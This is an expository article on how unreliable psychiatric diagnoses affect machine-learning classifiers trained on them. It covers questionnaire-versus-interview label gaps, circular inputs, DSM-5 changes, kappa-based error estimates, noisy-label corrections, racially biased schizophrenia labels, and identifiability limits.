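Even for the same people, the training target depends on where researchers get the label. *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence* (Levis, Benedetti and colleagues, 2020) pooled 44 studies in which 9,242 people completed both the PHQ-9 and a semi-structured DSM interview, no more than two weeks apart. At the usual cut-off of 10, the questionnaire classified 24.6% of them as having depression, while the interview classified 12.1%. A well-calibrated classifier would therefore give these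 people an average probability of depression of about 25% if its labels came from the questionnaire, or about 12% if they came from the interview.

A cut-off with 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity would produce roughly this gap. Of every 100 people, about 12 have the interview diagnosis, and the questionnaire flags 10 of them. It also flags about 13 of the 88 who don't. When depression is rare, false positives far outnumber true positives. In studies where fewer than 10% of people had the interview diagnosis, the questionnaire flagged 3.8 times as many people as the interview on average, compared with 1.3 times where at least 20% had it.

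Levis and colleagues then looked for a better cut-off. At 14, the questionnaire's overall rate was within half a percentage point of the interview's, but in individual studies it ranged from 19 points below to 30 points above. Age, sex, the country's level of development and the type of clinic didn't explain the differences, so developers can't simply apply a standard correction to their labels. Most participants were patients in medical settings, where physical illness can also cause fatigue and poor sleep, so the gap might be different in the general population.

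Two sources can also give similar totals while identifying different people. *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9* reports on a national survey of 4,483 German adults. A stricter way of scoring the PHQ-9, modelled on the DSM rule, found current depression in 2.7% of them, and a diagnostic interview found it in 3.9%. Both methods identified only 1.5% as cases, for a kappa of 0.43. About 70% of the people identified by either method were therefore identified by only one.

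The German survey used a fully structured interview, which interviewers can conduct without clinical training. Levis and colleagues report that, compared with semi-structured interviews, fully structured ones classify more people with mild symptoms as depressed and fewer people with severe symptoms. If a paper describes its labels only as "diagnosis by structured interview", the classifier's target could therefore be the diagnosis from either kind of interview.

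Research on how common depression is relies mostly on questionnaires. In *Comparison of depression prevalence estimates in meta-analyses*, Levis, Yan and colleagues (2019) found that 77% of 2,094 such studies used screening questionnaires or rating scales, while 13% used validated interviews. The reviews that pooled these studies described the methods accurately in their abstracts for only 17 of 81 estimates. Studies can also use people's own reports of a past diagnosis, but Shani and Stade note that these agree only modestly with interviews.

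Labels from ordinary clinics also depend on who reaches a clinic. *Mid‐childhood autism sibling recurrence in infants with a family history of autism* followed the younger siblings of autistic children. By mid-childhood, researchers had diagnosed autism in 59 of them, but only 37 also had a diagnosis from a local clinic. Those 37 had weaker everyday skills and more trouble paying attention than the other 22, although these differences were less clear when the researchers considered several measures together. A classifier trained on the local diagnoses might partly learn what leads a family or a school to ask for an assessment.

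### When the inputs contain the diagnosis

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on people's nine PHQ-9 answers, with "a total of 10 or more" as the label. A classifier that adds up the answers and checks whether the total is at least 10 will be right every time, because that is how the label is defined. Its perfect score is no evidence that the questionnaire measures depression.

Research on autism has a less obvious version of this circularity. Specialists often assess autism with the Autism Diagnostic Interview-Revised (ADI-R), in which a trained interviewer asks a parent or carer 93 questions. In 2012, *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Shorten the Behavioral Diagnosis of Autism* reported that seven of the questions were 99.97% as effective as the instrument's full scoring rule at classifying 2,867 people with autism. But the scoring rule adds up answers to ADI-R questions, so some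 small set of those answers was always likely to predict the result. The researchers also left out people whose results fell between the autism and non-autism groups. In separate test data, the seven questions identified nearly all of the 1,976 people with autism but misclassified eight of the 17 without it. That is a balanced accuracy of about 76%, though 17 people are too few for a firm estimate.

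Other researchers tried to shorten the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS), in which an examiner plays and talks with a child and then scores the child's behaviour. One early classifier reached 99.7% sensitivity and 94% specificity with eight of the 29 scores. *Neurodevelopmental heterogeneity and computational approaches for understanding autism* objects that the examiners were highly trained and had drawn on everything they saw in the session. An examiner who had watched only enough to give eight scores might have given different ones.

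Stroth, Tauscher and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of the most indicative and discriminative features from diagnostic instruments*, ran a harder test using records of 1,032 children from four specialist centres. Most of the children without autism had come to those centres with other disorders or developmental delays. The label was a clinician's overall judgement, based on the ADOS and the ADI-R as well as medical history and other examinations. Classifiers given all the ADOS scores matched the label for 82% of held-out children who did not yet speak in phrases and 85% of those who did. Classifiers given only six or seven scores matched it for 78% and 83%.

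These figures are much lower than the 2012 figures. The comparison children were harder to tell apart from the autistic ones, and the label was less dependent on the inputs, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. Stroth and colleagues acknowledge that some circularity remains, and say there is little alternative because no independent criterion could replace the clinician's judgement. They consider it acceptable for finding out which behaviours clinicians should learn to look for, and that seems fair. Circular inputs do no harm if the aim is to shorten a test or copy a scoring rule, but the resulting accuracy can't show that the diagnosis is valid or that a program could make it from other information.

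Cognoa built on this early work to develop Canvas Dx, the first authorized diagnostic system for autism. According to *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses*, the final research version combined questionnaires for carers and health professionals with an analysis of smartphone videos. In the finished product, 81% of positive results and 98% of negative results were correct. Questionnaires and videos provide a better test than the specialist's own score sheet, although a parent may well describe the same behaviour to the program and to the specialist.

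### Traces of a diagnosis

A diagnosis changes what happens to a patient, and some of the consequences, such as medication, end up in the data. Suppose that 60 of a clinic's 100 patients with a depression label take an antidepressant, as do 45 of the 900 patients without the label, perhaps for pain or anxiety. A rule that labeled everyone on an antidepressant as depressed would use no information about mood. It would still have 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity, for a balanced accuracy of 77.5%.

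Testing on held-out patients wouldn't expose the problem, because they have prescriptions too. The problem would appear when a doctor used the classifier on new patients who hadn't started treatment, and it missed everyone with depression. Developers can remove prescriptions from the inputs, or use only data from before the first diagnosis. Less obvious traces, such as more frequent appointments or a drug's side effects, are harder to remove.

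A classifier can also rely on something that precedes an illness and is common, but not universal, among people who have it. Hedderich and Eickhoff (2020), in *Machine learning for psychiatry*, imagine a classifier that detects traces of childhood trauma in brain scans because many of the depressed people in its training data had such a history. It might classify a depressed person without that history as healthy. They recommend collecting much more biographical information alongside scans and having clinicians examine the people a classifier misclassifies. If it labels a healthy volunteer "depressed", the cause might be a technical fault, a life event shared with depressed patients, or mild symptoms that fall short of a diagnosis.

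They also question whether perfect agreement with clinicians' labels is worth aiming for, because they too regard the diagnoses as conventions and because a clinician can get the label more easily by interviewing the patient.

### A new edition changes the target

The fourth edition of the DSM had separate diagnoses for autistic disorder, Asperger's disorder and "pervasive developmental disorder not otherwise specified" (PDD-NOS), for people who had some of the features but did not fit the other diagnoses. In 2013 the DSM-5 merged them into autism spectrum disorder, which has a single set of criteria and requires restricted or repetitive behaviour.

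*Design and Cohort Characteristics of the Social Spectrum Study* reports on 176 Dutch children whom psychologists assessed under both editions. Under the old criteria, 98 had one of the three diagnoses, but only 65 met the new criteria for autism spectrum disorder. Of the children with autistic disorder, 56 of 61 still qualified, compared with five of the 32 with PDD-NOS. The 33 who lost the diagnosis had shown less restricted and repetitive behaviour than those who kept it. A classifier trained on the older labels could reproduce them accurately and still diagnose autism in most of these 33 children.

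Estimates of DSM-5's effect on autism diagnoses vary widely. *How Will DSM-5 Affect Autism Diagnosis?* (Kulage, Smaldone and Cohn, 2014) pooled 14 studies and found a 31% drop, with individual studies ranging from 7% to 68%. When researchers later pooled 33 studies, the estimate fell to about 21%.

US health authorities monitor autism by reviewing children's records, and for 2014 they applied the definitions from DSM-5 and the previous edition to the same records. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children Aged 4 Years* reports that 1,237 four-year-olds met at least one definition. Of these, 974 met both, 234 met only the older one and 29 met only the newer one. The change was smaller for eight-year-olds. *Prevalence of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children Aged 8 Years* reports DSM-5 counts about 3% lower for boys and 6% lower for girls, and agreement between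 the two definitions had a kappa of 0.85.

Some of this agreement comes from older diagnoses. In *Comparison of autism spectrum disorder surveillance status*, a study of records from Atlanta, the two editions agreed with a kappa of 0.80. Kappa fell to 0.63 when the researchers excluded children who counted as DSM-5 cases only because they already had an autism diagnosis.

Among eight-year-olds with no earlier autism diagnosis or special-education classification, 47% fewer met the DSM-5 definition than the older one. Undiagnosed children are the ones for whom a doctor would want a diagnostic classifier, so the small change among eight-year-olds overall is a poor reason to train one on a mixture of old and new labels.

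## How much harm do wrong labels do when a right answer exists?

In this section, we assume that each person either has a disorder or doesn't, whatever clinicians think, and that a label is wrong when it doesn't match this true status. Computer scientists call such errors label noise and have a well-developed theory of how much a classifier can tolerate. Applying the theory to psychiatry requires an estimate of how often diagnoses are wrong. Nobody can look up a patient's true status, so the estimate has to come from how often clinicians disagree with each other.

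### How often clinicians disagree

The best-known figures come from the DSM-5 field trials, reported in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013). Researchers at 11 academic centres, seven for adults and four for children, assigned each patient at random to two clinicians, who interviewed the patient four hours to two weeks apart. Each clinician interviewed in their usual way, without knowing of any earlier diagnosis, then recorded on a computerized checklist which criteria the patient met. The trials included patients with several disorders or an unclear clinical picture, whom earlier trials had often left out.

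| Diagnosis | Kappa, all sites | Lowest and highest site |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75, 0.80 |
| Autism spectrum disorder (children) | 0.69 | 0.66, 0.72 |
| PTSD | 0.67 | 0.63, 0.69 |
| ADHD (children) | 0.61 | 0.45, 0.71 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27, 0.73 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39, 0.50 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | one site |
| Major depression (adults) | 0.28 | 0.13, 0.42 |
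| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | one site |

The 95% confidence interval for depression runs from 0.20 to 0.35, so sampling error doesn't explain the low figure. The researchers attributed part of it to comorbidity. At the Houston site, most patients with depression, PTSD, generalized anxiety or an alcohol problem had more than one of the four. If one clinician records all four diagnoses and a colleague thinks PTSD accounts for every symptom, they agree on PTSD and disagree on the other three. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, a journal editorial, says that the criteria for depression cover everyone from gravely disabled patients to people who never seek treatment. It also notes that the clinicians had only one interview with each patient. A doctor who has known a patient for years may do better.

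Psychiatrists disagreed about how bad these results were. The field-trial researchers described kappas from 0.40 to 0.59 as "good" and those from 0.20 to 0.39 as "questionable". Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, point out that leading researchers in the 1970s accepted only values above 0.7. The DSM-5 team had argued before the results came in that psychiatry should not hold itself to a higher standard than the rest of medicine. Two doctors who separately check the same patients for anaemia by looking inside the eyelid, for example, reach a kappa between 0.36 and 0.60. Psychiatrists who had run the DSM-III trials objected that their clinicians had reached 0.66 in ordinary practice. But the older figures are poor evidence that diagnosis has become less reliable, because those clinicians had chosen which patients to assess,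 nobody had checked that they worked independently, and few diagnoses had as many as 25 cases.

Researchers who use structured interviews get better agreement. *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders* (Xie, Nordgaard and colleagues, 2026) pooled 46 studies in which people had the same kind of interview twice. The average kappa was 0.65 across mental disorders, with averages for particular disorders ranging from 0.55 for schizophrenia and related psychoses to 0.74 for bipolar disorders. *Inter-rater reliability of psychiatric diagnosis* (Di Forti, Liccione and Scarpazza, 2025) pooled results separately for each group of disorders and found kappas between 0.60 and 0.73. PTSD had the lowest kappa of these groups, although it was among the most reliable diagnoses in the field trials. The kappa for a diagnosis varies, so developers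 need a figure for the kind of label they are using.

### From kappa to an error rate

Under some simple assumptions, kappa gives the error rate directly. Suppose that half the patients have depression, and that each clinician gets any given patient wrong with probability e. This probability is the same for ill and healthy patients, and one clinician's mistakes are unrelated to the other's. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². Each of them diagnoses half the patients, so chance agreement is 0.5. Therefore

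kappa = [(1 − e)² + e² − 0.5] / 0.5 = 1 − 4e + 4e² = (1 − 2e)²

For depression, kappa is 0.28, so 1 − 2e is 0.53 and the error rate e is about 23.5%. A perfect depression detector would then match one clinician's label for only 76.5% of patients. For PTSD, kappa is 0.67, so e is 9% and a perfect detector would match 91% of the labels. Structured interviews have an average kappa of 0.65, which gives an error rate of about 10%.

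In practice, fewer than half of patients have depression. Clinicians at the four adult sites diagnosed it in between 19% and 37% of patients. If π is the share who truly have the disorder and p is the share who get the diagnosis, the formula becomes

kappa = (1 − 2e)² × π(1 − π) / [p(1 − p)]

where p = e + (1 − 2e) × π. With a kappa of 0.28 and a diagnosis rate of 30%, the error rate falls to about 19%, and only 18% of patients truly have depression. The perfect detector now matches 81% of the labels. But its balanced accuracy, measured against those labels, is only 72%. Because healthy patients greatly outnumber ill ones, about half of the patients labelled "depression" don't have it. The detector is right to reject them, but each rejection counts as a miss.

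This calculation still assumes that clinicians are equally likely to err in either direction. A single kappa isn't enough to confirm this, because many combinations of missed cases, false diagnoses and prevalence produce the same value.

Shared mistakes are more troublesome because they raise kappa. In a clinic where half the patients are ill, as before, 15% of patients might give every clinician the wrong impression. Half of that 15% are depressed people who talk only about their back pain, and the other half are healthy people who seem depressed because they are exhausted. Each clinician also misreads 23.5% of the impressions patients give. Kappa is still 0.28, since both clinicians are reading the same impression, but only 69% of their labels are correct. Someone who knew only kappa couldn't distinguish this clinic from one where 76.5% of labels are correct.

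### Random errors

Angluin and Laird (1987), in *Learning from Noisy Examples*, analysed the simplest kind of label noise. In their model, each example starts with its correct label, and a random process then flips each label with the same probability. They showed that a program can still learn the correct rule as long as that probability is below one half.

To see why, take a group of people with identical inputs, of whom a share q truly have depression. If labels flip with probability e, the share who carry the label is

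P(label given inputs) = e + (1 − 2e) × q

With e at 23.5%, a true share of 90% becomes 71%, 60% becomes 55%, 40% becomes 45% and 10% becomes 29%. Each figure moves towards 50% without crossing it. A classifier that answers "depression" whenever the probability is above 50% would therefore give each person the same answer as it would have if trained on perfect labels. Its probabilities would be wrong, but anyone who knew e could correct them by subtracting e and dividing by 1 − 2e.

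Random errors increase the amount of data a classifier needs. If a fraction e of the labels are wrong, every difference between groups of patients shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. Random variation in a sample falls only with the square root of its size, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many patients. The number of patients needed therefore grows by a factor of about 1 / (1 − 2e)². *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* proves that sample sizes of this order are enough, up to logarithmic factors, for a very broad range of classifiers. If half the patients are ill, 1 / (1 − 2e)² equals 1 divided by kappa. With a kappa of 0.28, a developer would need about 3,600 patients to learn as much as from 1,000 perfectly labelled ones. If 40% of labels were wrong, the developer would need 25,000.

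The guarantee depends on the classifier being flexible enough to represent the correct rule. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) reports that with simple models, typically linear ones, even mild random noise can lead to results little better than guessing. The proof uses specially constructed data, so it doesn't show that every linear classifier will fail. But many psychiatric classifiers are linear, so their developers can't assume the guarantee applies.

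### When missed cases outnumber false diagnoses

Clinicians rarely err equally in both directions. A busy family doctor probably misses more cases of depression than they wrongly diagnose. In the earlier example, clinicians diagnosed half of the people with a condition and a tenth of the rest. The best possible classifier trained on their labels returns 0.1 + 0.4 × q. This is only 50% even for a group in which everyone is ill, so with the usual threshold the classifier would never diagnose anybody.

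The classifier still ranks the patients correctly, so the simplest remedy is to move the threshold. A true probability of 50% corresponds to 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 30% on the classifier's scale, so the threshold for "depression" should be 30%.

Natarajan, Tewari and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to build the correction into training, for any loss. Write m for the share of true cases that clinicians miss and f for the share of healthy people they wrongly diagnose. L(yes) is the ordinary loss when the right answer is "depression", and L(no) is the loss when it is "no depression". The training program then replaces the ordinary loss as follows:

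- if the label is "depression", it uses [(1 − f) × L(yes) − m × L(no)] / (1 − m − f)
- if the label is "no depression", it uses [(1 − m) × L(no) − f × L(yes)] / (1 − m − f)

If the classifier gives a patient an 80% probability of depression, the cross-entropy loss is 0.223 for L(yes) and 1.609 for L(no). In the example, m is 0.5 and f is 0.1, so the corrected loss is −1.510 if the patient has the label and 1.956 if not. A patient with depression is equally likely to have the label or not, so the average corrected loss is 0.5 × (−1.510) + 0.5 × 1.956 = 0.223. A healthy patient has a 10% chance of having the label, so the average is 0.1 × (−1.510) + 0.9 × 1.956 = 1.609. In both cases, the average equals the loss calculated from the correct label.

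The correction can't remove the randomness in individual labels. In the example, two patients with the same true status and the same prediction can have losses of −1.510 and 1.956, so a small sample may give a poor result. As m + f approaches 1, the labels carry less information, and the formula divides by a number close to zero.

### Why a classifier can be more accurate than its labels

Natarajan and colleagues also tested their methods on artificial data, where they knew the correct answers. Even when they made 40% of the training labels wrong, the resulting classifiers were right more than 88% of the time.

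This is possible because a classifier combines information from many people. Imagine 100 patients who have the same inputs and are all ill. If 40% of their labels are wrong, 60 say "depression" and 40 say "no depression". A classifier that gives all of them the same answer will go with the majority and be right about all 100. It can't learn to reproduce the 40 errors, because nothing in the inputs distinguishes those patients from the others. (A classifier with enough inputs to tell every patient apart could memorize the errors, which is another form of overfitting.)

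A developer who has only noisy labels to test with would not see this improvement. If 40% of the test labels were also wrong, a classifier that is right 88% of the time would match only 0.88 × 0.6 + 0.12 × 0.4 = 58% of them, barely better than chance. A low score can therefore result from noisy labels, which researchers also have to consider when they interpret brain-scan results for depression.

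With real patients, a developer can measure the effect of wrong labels only if the test labels are better than the training labels. Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues (2026), in *Improved automatic speech-based cognitive assessment using neuropsychologically calibrated diagnostic labels*, had such a test set for dementia and milder cognitive impairment. Their training data came from 720 people who had talked to an automated interviewer, nearly all from outside the clinics. Many of the diagnoses were only self-reported. The researchers replaced unreliable labels with ones based on the participants' cognitive test scores. They then trained classifiers on the speech transcripts and tested them on 150 other people whose diagnoses clinicians had confirmed.

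The new labels raised the F1 score for separating impaired people from healthy ones from 0.70 to 0.83. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flagged people who are impaired, and its maximum is 1. The 0.83 comes from the best of several relabelling methods, so it is probably somewhat too high. The gains on three outside datasets were smaller, between 0.04 and 0.09.

The method assumes that cut-offs on the cognitive tests track true impairment. This is reasonable for dementia, which damages the abilities the tests measure. Relabelling depression with PHQ-9 scores would be harder to justify, because the usual cut-off flags about twice as many people as a diagnostic interview does.

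### Estimating error rates from several raters

Natarajan and colleagues' formula works only if the error rates m and f are known. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes this requirement as the bottleneck in practice and proposes a method that doesn't need the rates. Researchers who have several diagnoses for each patient can estimate the rates with a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979.

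When three clinicians assess the same patients, their error rates can be calculated from how often they agree, without knowing which patients are ill. This works if their mistakes are independent and each clinician is as likely to mislabel an ill patient as a healthy one. Suppose A and B agree on 74% of patients, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If e is a clinician's error rate, then twice a pair's agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of their two values of 1 − 2e. The products are 0.48 for A and B, 0.32 for A and C, and 0.24 for B and C. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, which is the square of A's value. A's value is therefore 0.8, and A's error rate is 10%. The same calculation gives error rates of 20% for B and 30% for C.

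Dawid and Skene's method also handles clinicians who err more often in one direction. It starts with a guess about each patient, such as the majority diagnosis, and estimates each clinician's error rates as if that guess were correct. It then uses those rates to calculate a new probability of depression for each patient, giving more weight to the more accurate clinicians, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The result can differ a lot from a majority vote. If half of all patients have depression, and B and C diagnose it but A disagrees, the probability that the patient has it is only 51%, because A is much more accurate.

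*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) uses this approach to check a classifier's calibration and shows how many raters it requires. With three raters, there are seven unknowns (two error rates for each rater, plus the share of patients who are ill). The frequencies of the eight combinations of answers provide seven independent numbers, which is just enough. Two raters provide only three numbers for five unknowns. Two can be enough, though, if the researcher splits the patients into two groups with different shares of ill patients, for instance by using a classifier's scores. That gives six numbers for six unknowns, provided that each rater's error rates are the same in both groups.

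Hanada and Futami must assume that raters' mistakes are independent given a patient's true status, and that error rates don't vary with the classifier's score. They must also assume that a designated rater does better than chance; otherwise, swapping "ill" and "healthy" throughout would explain the data equally well. Psychiatric labels are likely to violate both assumptions about errors. Clinicians learn from the same manuals and can be misled by the same patients. A classifier's score will also often be lowest or highest for the patients who are easiest to diagnose.

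### Some patients are harder to diagnose than others

Boberg and colleagues gave 1,038 doctors who worked in psychiatry in 19 countries one or two of nine written cases and asked them to choose a diagnosis from a list of 30. Everyone who read a given case had the same information, apart from translation and small local changes, but two doctors agreed only about 55% of the time. Agreement was 0.48 on a measure that works like kappa but allows for many raters. It was not significantly better among more experienced doctors.

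Experts had settled on a reference diagnosis for each case. The researchers didn't regard these diagnoses as definitive, but the diagnoses can serve as the right answers here. The share of doctors who gave the reference diagnosis was 94% for the bipolar case, 92% for the OCD case and 88% for the depression case. It ranged from 37% to 54% for three cases of schizophrenia and one of a related condition, schizotypal disorder.

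The mistakes also followed patterns. In one of the schizophrenia cases, 41% of doctors diagnosed OCD and 37% schizophrenia. In another, 45% diagnosed a personality disorder and 43% schizophrenia. Boberg and colleagues suggest that doctors focused on a conspicuous feature, such as obsessions, and gave too little weight to the psychotic symptoms that should have determined the diagnosis.

Input-dependent noise, where label errors are more common for some kinds of patients than others, isn't always harmful. If errors are equally likely in both directions for every kind of patient, and always below 50%, the best decision boundary stays where it is, by the same argument as for random errors. But the classifier may need far more data about patients who are hard to diagnose, and these are often the patients a doctor would want help with.

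When a mistake is more common than the right answer, more data doesn't help. Suppose a developer collected records of a million patients who resembled the first schizophrenia case, each with one doctor's diagnosis. The best possible classifier would return OCD every time, because it is the most likely label. Collecting diagnoses from several doctors for each patient and taking a vote wouldn't help either, since the most common diagnosis would still be OCD. Dawid and Skene's method could even rate the doctors who recognized schizophrenia as the unreliable ones.

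The correction still works in principle. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) describes a version of the corrected loss in which the error rates can differ for every set of inputs. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) develops a general theory of this kind of label noise, which earlier work had mostly left aside. But someone still has to supply the error rates, and they can't be worked out from ordinary training data. In the earlier example, 60% of the patients were ill but only 34% got the label. The data would look the same if 34% were ill and the clinicians made no mistakes.

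Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, prove that this ambiguity exists even when error rates don't depend on the inputs. They resolve it by assuming a shape for the true relationship. With two classes, they assume that the probability of illness follows a logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from near 0% to near 100% as a weighted sum of the inputs increases. If the share of patients with the diagnosis levels off at 70% among those with the most severe symptoms, the method estimates that clinicians miss 30% of cases.

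The inference is only as reliable as the curve. Perhaps only 70% of people with those symptoms have the disorder, and the clinicians are right about all of them. Zhang and colleagues also assume that errors depend only on a patient's true status, but Boberg and colleagues' results contradict this for psychiatric diagnoses.

### Schizophrenia diagnoses in Black patients

Errors can also depend on who the patient is. Clinicians in the United States diagnose schizophrenia in Black patients more than twice as often as in white patients, and the difference has persisted for decades. Some of it may reflect real differences in risk, such as those caused by poverty and discrimination. But researchers have also found signs of misdiagnosis, especially among Black patients with severe depression or bipolar disorder. Clinicians seem to give these patients' mood symptoms less weight than their psychotic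 symptoms. Structured interviews haven't eliminated the difference. Nobody knows exactly how much of it is error, so the following numbers are only an illustration.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 Black and 1,000 white patients, and 100 in each group have schizophrenia. Clinicians recognize 80% of the cases in each group, but they also wrongly diagnose schizophrenia in 20% of the Black patients and 4% of the white patients who don't have it.

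| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 100 |
| True cases with the diagnosis | 80 | 80 |
| Others with the diagnosis | 180 | 36 |
| Total with the diagnosis | 260 | 116 |

Black patients receive the diagnosis 2.2 times as often as white patients, although the disorder is equally common in both groups. If a classifier is trained on these labels and its inputs include race, the best possible version returns 0.20 + 0.60 × q for Black patients and 0.04 + 0.76 × q for white patients, where q is the true probability of schizophrenia. For two patients with the same symptoms and a true probability of 30%, it returns 38% for the Black patient and 27% for the white patient. With a threshold of 50%, it diagnoses Black patients whose true probability is above 50%, but white patients only above 61%. If the hospital used the classifier for screening and set the threshold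 at 30%, these cutoffs would be 17% for Black patients and 34% for white patients.

Removing race from the inputs doesn't correct the errors. If the other inputs don't correlate with race, the classifier returns 0.12 + 0.68 × q for everybody, which treats patients alike but spreads the false diagnoses over both groups. If the inputs include an address, a recording of speech or the name of a clinic, the classifier can recover much of the difference between the groups.

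The biased classifier would also score better on the usual test, because the test labels contain the same errors. A perfect detector of schizophrenia would match 94% of the white patients' labels but only 80% of the Black patients' labels. A developer comparing these figures might conclude that the perfect detector worked badly for Black patients and adjust it until its results matched the clinicians' labels.

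A developer who knew the error rates in each group could use Natarajan and colleagues' correction with separate values of m and f. Finding those rates requires better diagnoses for at least some patients. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) describes an efficient way to use a small number of expert reviews. Every record first gets an automated score. Human raters then label a random sample of the records, and an expert reviews a random part of that sample. A statistical model predicts the expert's label from all the other information, and the expert's actual decisions show how far off the predictions are on average.

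At the imaginary hospital, the model might predict schizophrenia for 26% of Black patients. If the reviewed patients had it 16 percentage points less often than the model predicted for them, the corrected estimate would be 10%. In tests with simulated labels and online comments, when the ordinary raters' labels were informative, Chew and Williams' estimates had errors 10 to 17% smaller than estimates from the expert's labels alone.

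The method estimates population figures and doesn't train a classifier, but a hospital could use such estimates to work out its clinicians' error rates. The method makes no assumption about the ordinary raters' mistakes, which can be correlated, concentrated among difficult patients or different for each race. The researcher must know each record's chance of review, and that chance must be above zero even for easy cases.

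Chew and Williams have to assume that the expert's label is correct, or at least the one the researcher wants. If the experts at the hospital also discounted mood symptoms in Black patients, their reviews would confirm many of the 180 false diagnoses, and the corrected classifier would keep making the same mistake.

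## What changes if there is no right answer behind the label?

Every error rate in the previous section assumed that each patient has a correct diagnosis. Kappa doesn't require that assumption. A kappa of 0.28 for depression measures how much two clinicians agree beyond chance, whatever depression turns out to be. But concluding from it that 23.5% of the labels are wrong requires that each patient either has the disorder or doesn't. If depression is a cut-off on a continuum, or several conditions under one name, there may be no true error rate for the 23.5% to estimate.

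### What labels and inputs leave open

Suppose 70% of people with the same classifier inputs have a depression label. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, give two explanations for a figure like this. Perhaps all of these people are ill and clinicians miss 30% of them. Or perhaps 70% are ill, and clinicians miss 10% of them and wrongly diagnose 23% of the people who are not ill. Data from more patients would make the 70% estimate more precise but would not favour either explanation. A third possibility, outside the theory, is that "having depression" only means being someone clinicians would diagnose, and they diagnose 70% of people like this.

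Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine its value. Zhang and colleagues prove that even the breadth of a disorder isn't identifiable from labels and inputs alone. For example, on a narrow definition, 80% of people with the label and 10% of people without it might have depression. A wider definition might also count some people whose inputs are just like those of healthy people, so that they make up a tenth of everyone who counts as depressed. On that definition, 89% of people with the label and 11% of people without it have depression. The clinicians' positive diagnoses now look more accurate, although the scans and labels haven't changed.

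Researchers get around this by adding assumptions. Liu and colleagues discuss anchor points, which are inputs that guarantee a particular true class. If everyone with a certain scan had depression, the share without the label would be the rate at which clinicians miss cases, but researchers would first have to find such a scan. *MIND* (2026) handles errors that depend on the inputs by assuming that they come from a limited number of types, each with its own rates.

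Another way is to collect more labels. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023) prove in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* that, in their model, a problem with C classes needs at least 2C − 1 labels for each case. That again means three for a yes-or-no diagnosis, but 59 if clinicians choose from a list of 30, as in Boberg and colleagues' study. Hardly any dataset has so many, so Nguyen and colleagues generate the extra labels from the cases with the most similar inputs. This worked well on several standard benchmarks, but it would work less well for the schizophrenia case that doctors most often diagnosed as OCD, because the labels of similar patients would often contain the same mistake.

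With enough labels, these methods can recover the true classes if such classes exist. Medical researchers use a related method, latent class analysis, to evaluate tests when they have no perfect reference. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* lists among its assumptions that all the tests concern the same underlying disease state. Getting an answer from the method doesn't show that this assumption holds for a psychiatric diagnosis.

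### Four worlds with the same score

A classifier might sort brain scans from equal numbers of people with and without a depression diagnosis with a balanced accuracy of about 62%. At least four quite different situations would produce that figure.

In the first case, depression is a real category and every label is correct, but the scan is a weak measure of it. Each person's scan gives a score, and the scores of depressed and healthy people form two normal (bell-shaped) curves with the same spread and with centres 0.61 standard deviations apart. The best threshold is halfway between the centres, and 62% of each group falls on the correct side of it.

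Noisy labels could have the same effect. In this scenario, depression is real and the classifier is right about 72.7% of people, but researchers score it against labels that have a kappa of 0.28 and are wrong for 23.5% of people. The classifier matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, which happens for 0.727 × 0.765 + 0.273 × 0.235 = 62% of people.

Or there may be no category, only a continuum. Everyone is depressed to some degree, and the label marks the upper half of the population. The scan score has a correlation of 0.37 with severity. If two normally distributed quantities have a correlation of r, the chance that a person is on the same side of the median for both is

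accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

For r = 0.37, this is again 62%.

Finally, the diagnosis could contain a hidden subgroup. For example, a quarter of the people with the label might have a condition that the scan detects perfectly, while the rest have scans just like those of healthy people. The classifier would then identify 25% of the patients and clear all the controls, for a balanced accuracy of 62.5%.

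In the first case, a developer should look for a better scan, and in the second, better labels. If the condition lies on a continuum, predicting severity would make more sense than predicting a yes or no. In the last case, the classifier has already detected something new, but its score doesn't show this.

### What would tell the worlds apart?

The table shows what three further pieces of evidence would look like. For now, it assumes that clinicians in the continuum world judge severity exactly, and that the classifier's scores in the noisy-label world also form two normal curves.

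| World | Kappa between two clinicians | Patients flagged if 5% of controls are flagged | Balanced accuracy with a perfect measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak measure | 1 | 15% | 100% |
| Noisy labels | 0.28 | 13% | 76.5% |
| Continuum | 1 | 15% | 100% |
| Hidden subgroup | 1 | 29% | 62.5% |

A second diagnosis for each patient identifies the noisy labels. The middle column comes from moving the classifier's threshold, which trades patients found against false alarms. Researchers plot this trade-off as a ROC curve. With a hidden subgroup, the classifier can find a quarter of the patients without any false alarms but does no better than guessing beyond that, which gives the curve an unusual shape. The other three curves are so similar that only a very large study could tell them apart.

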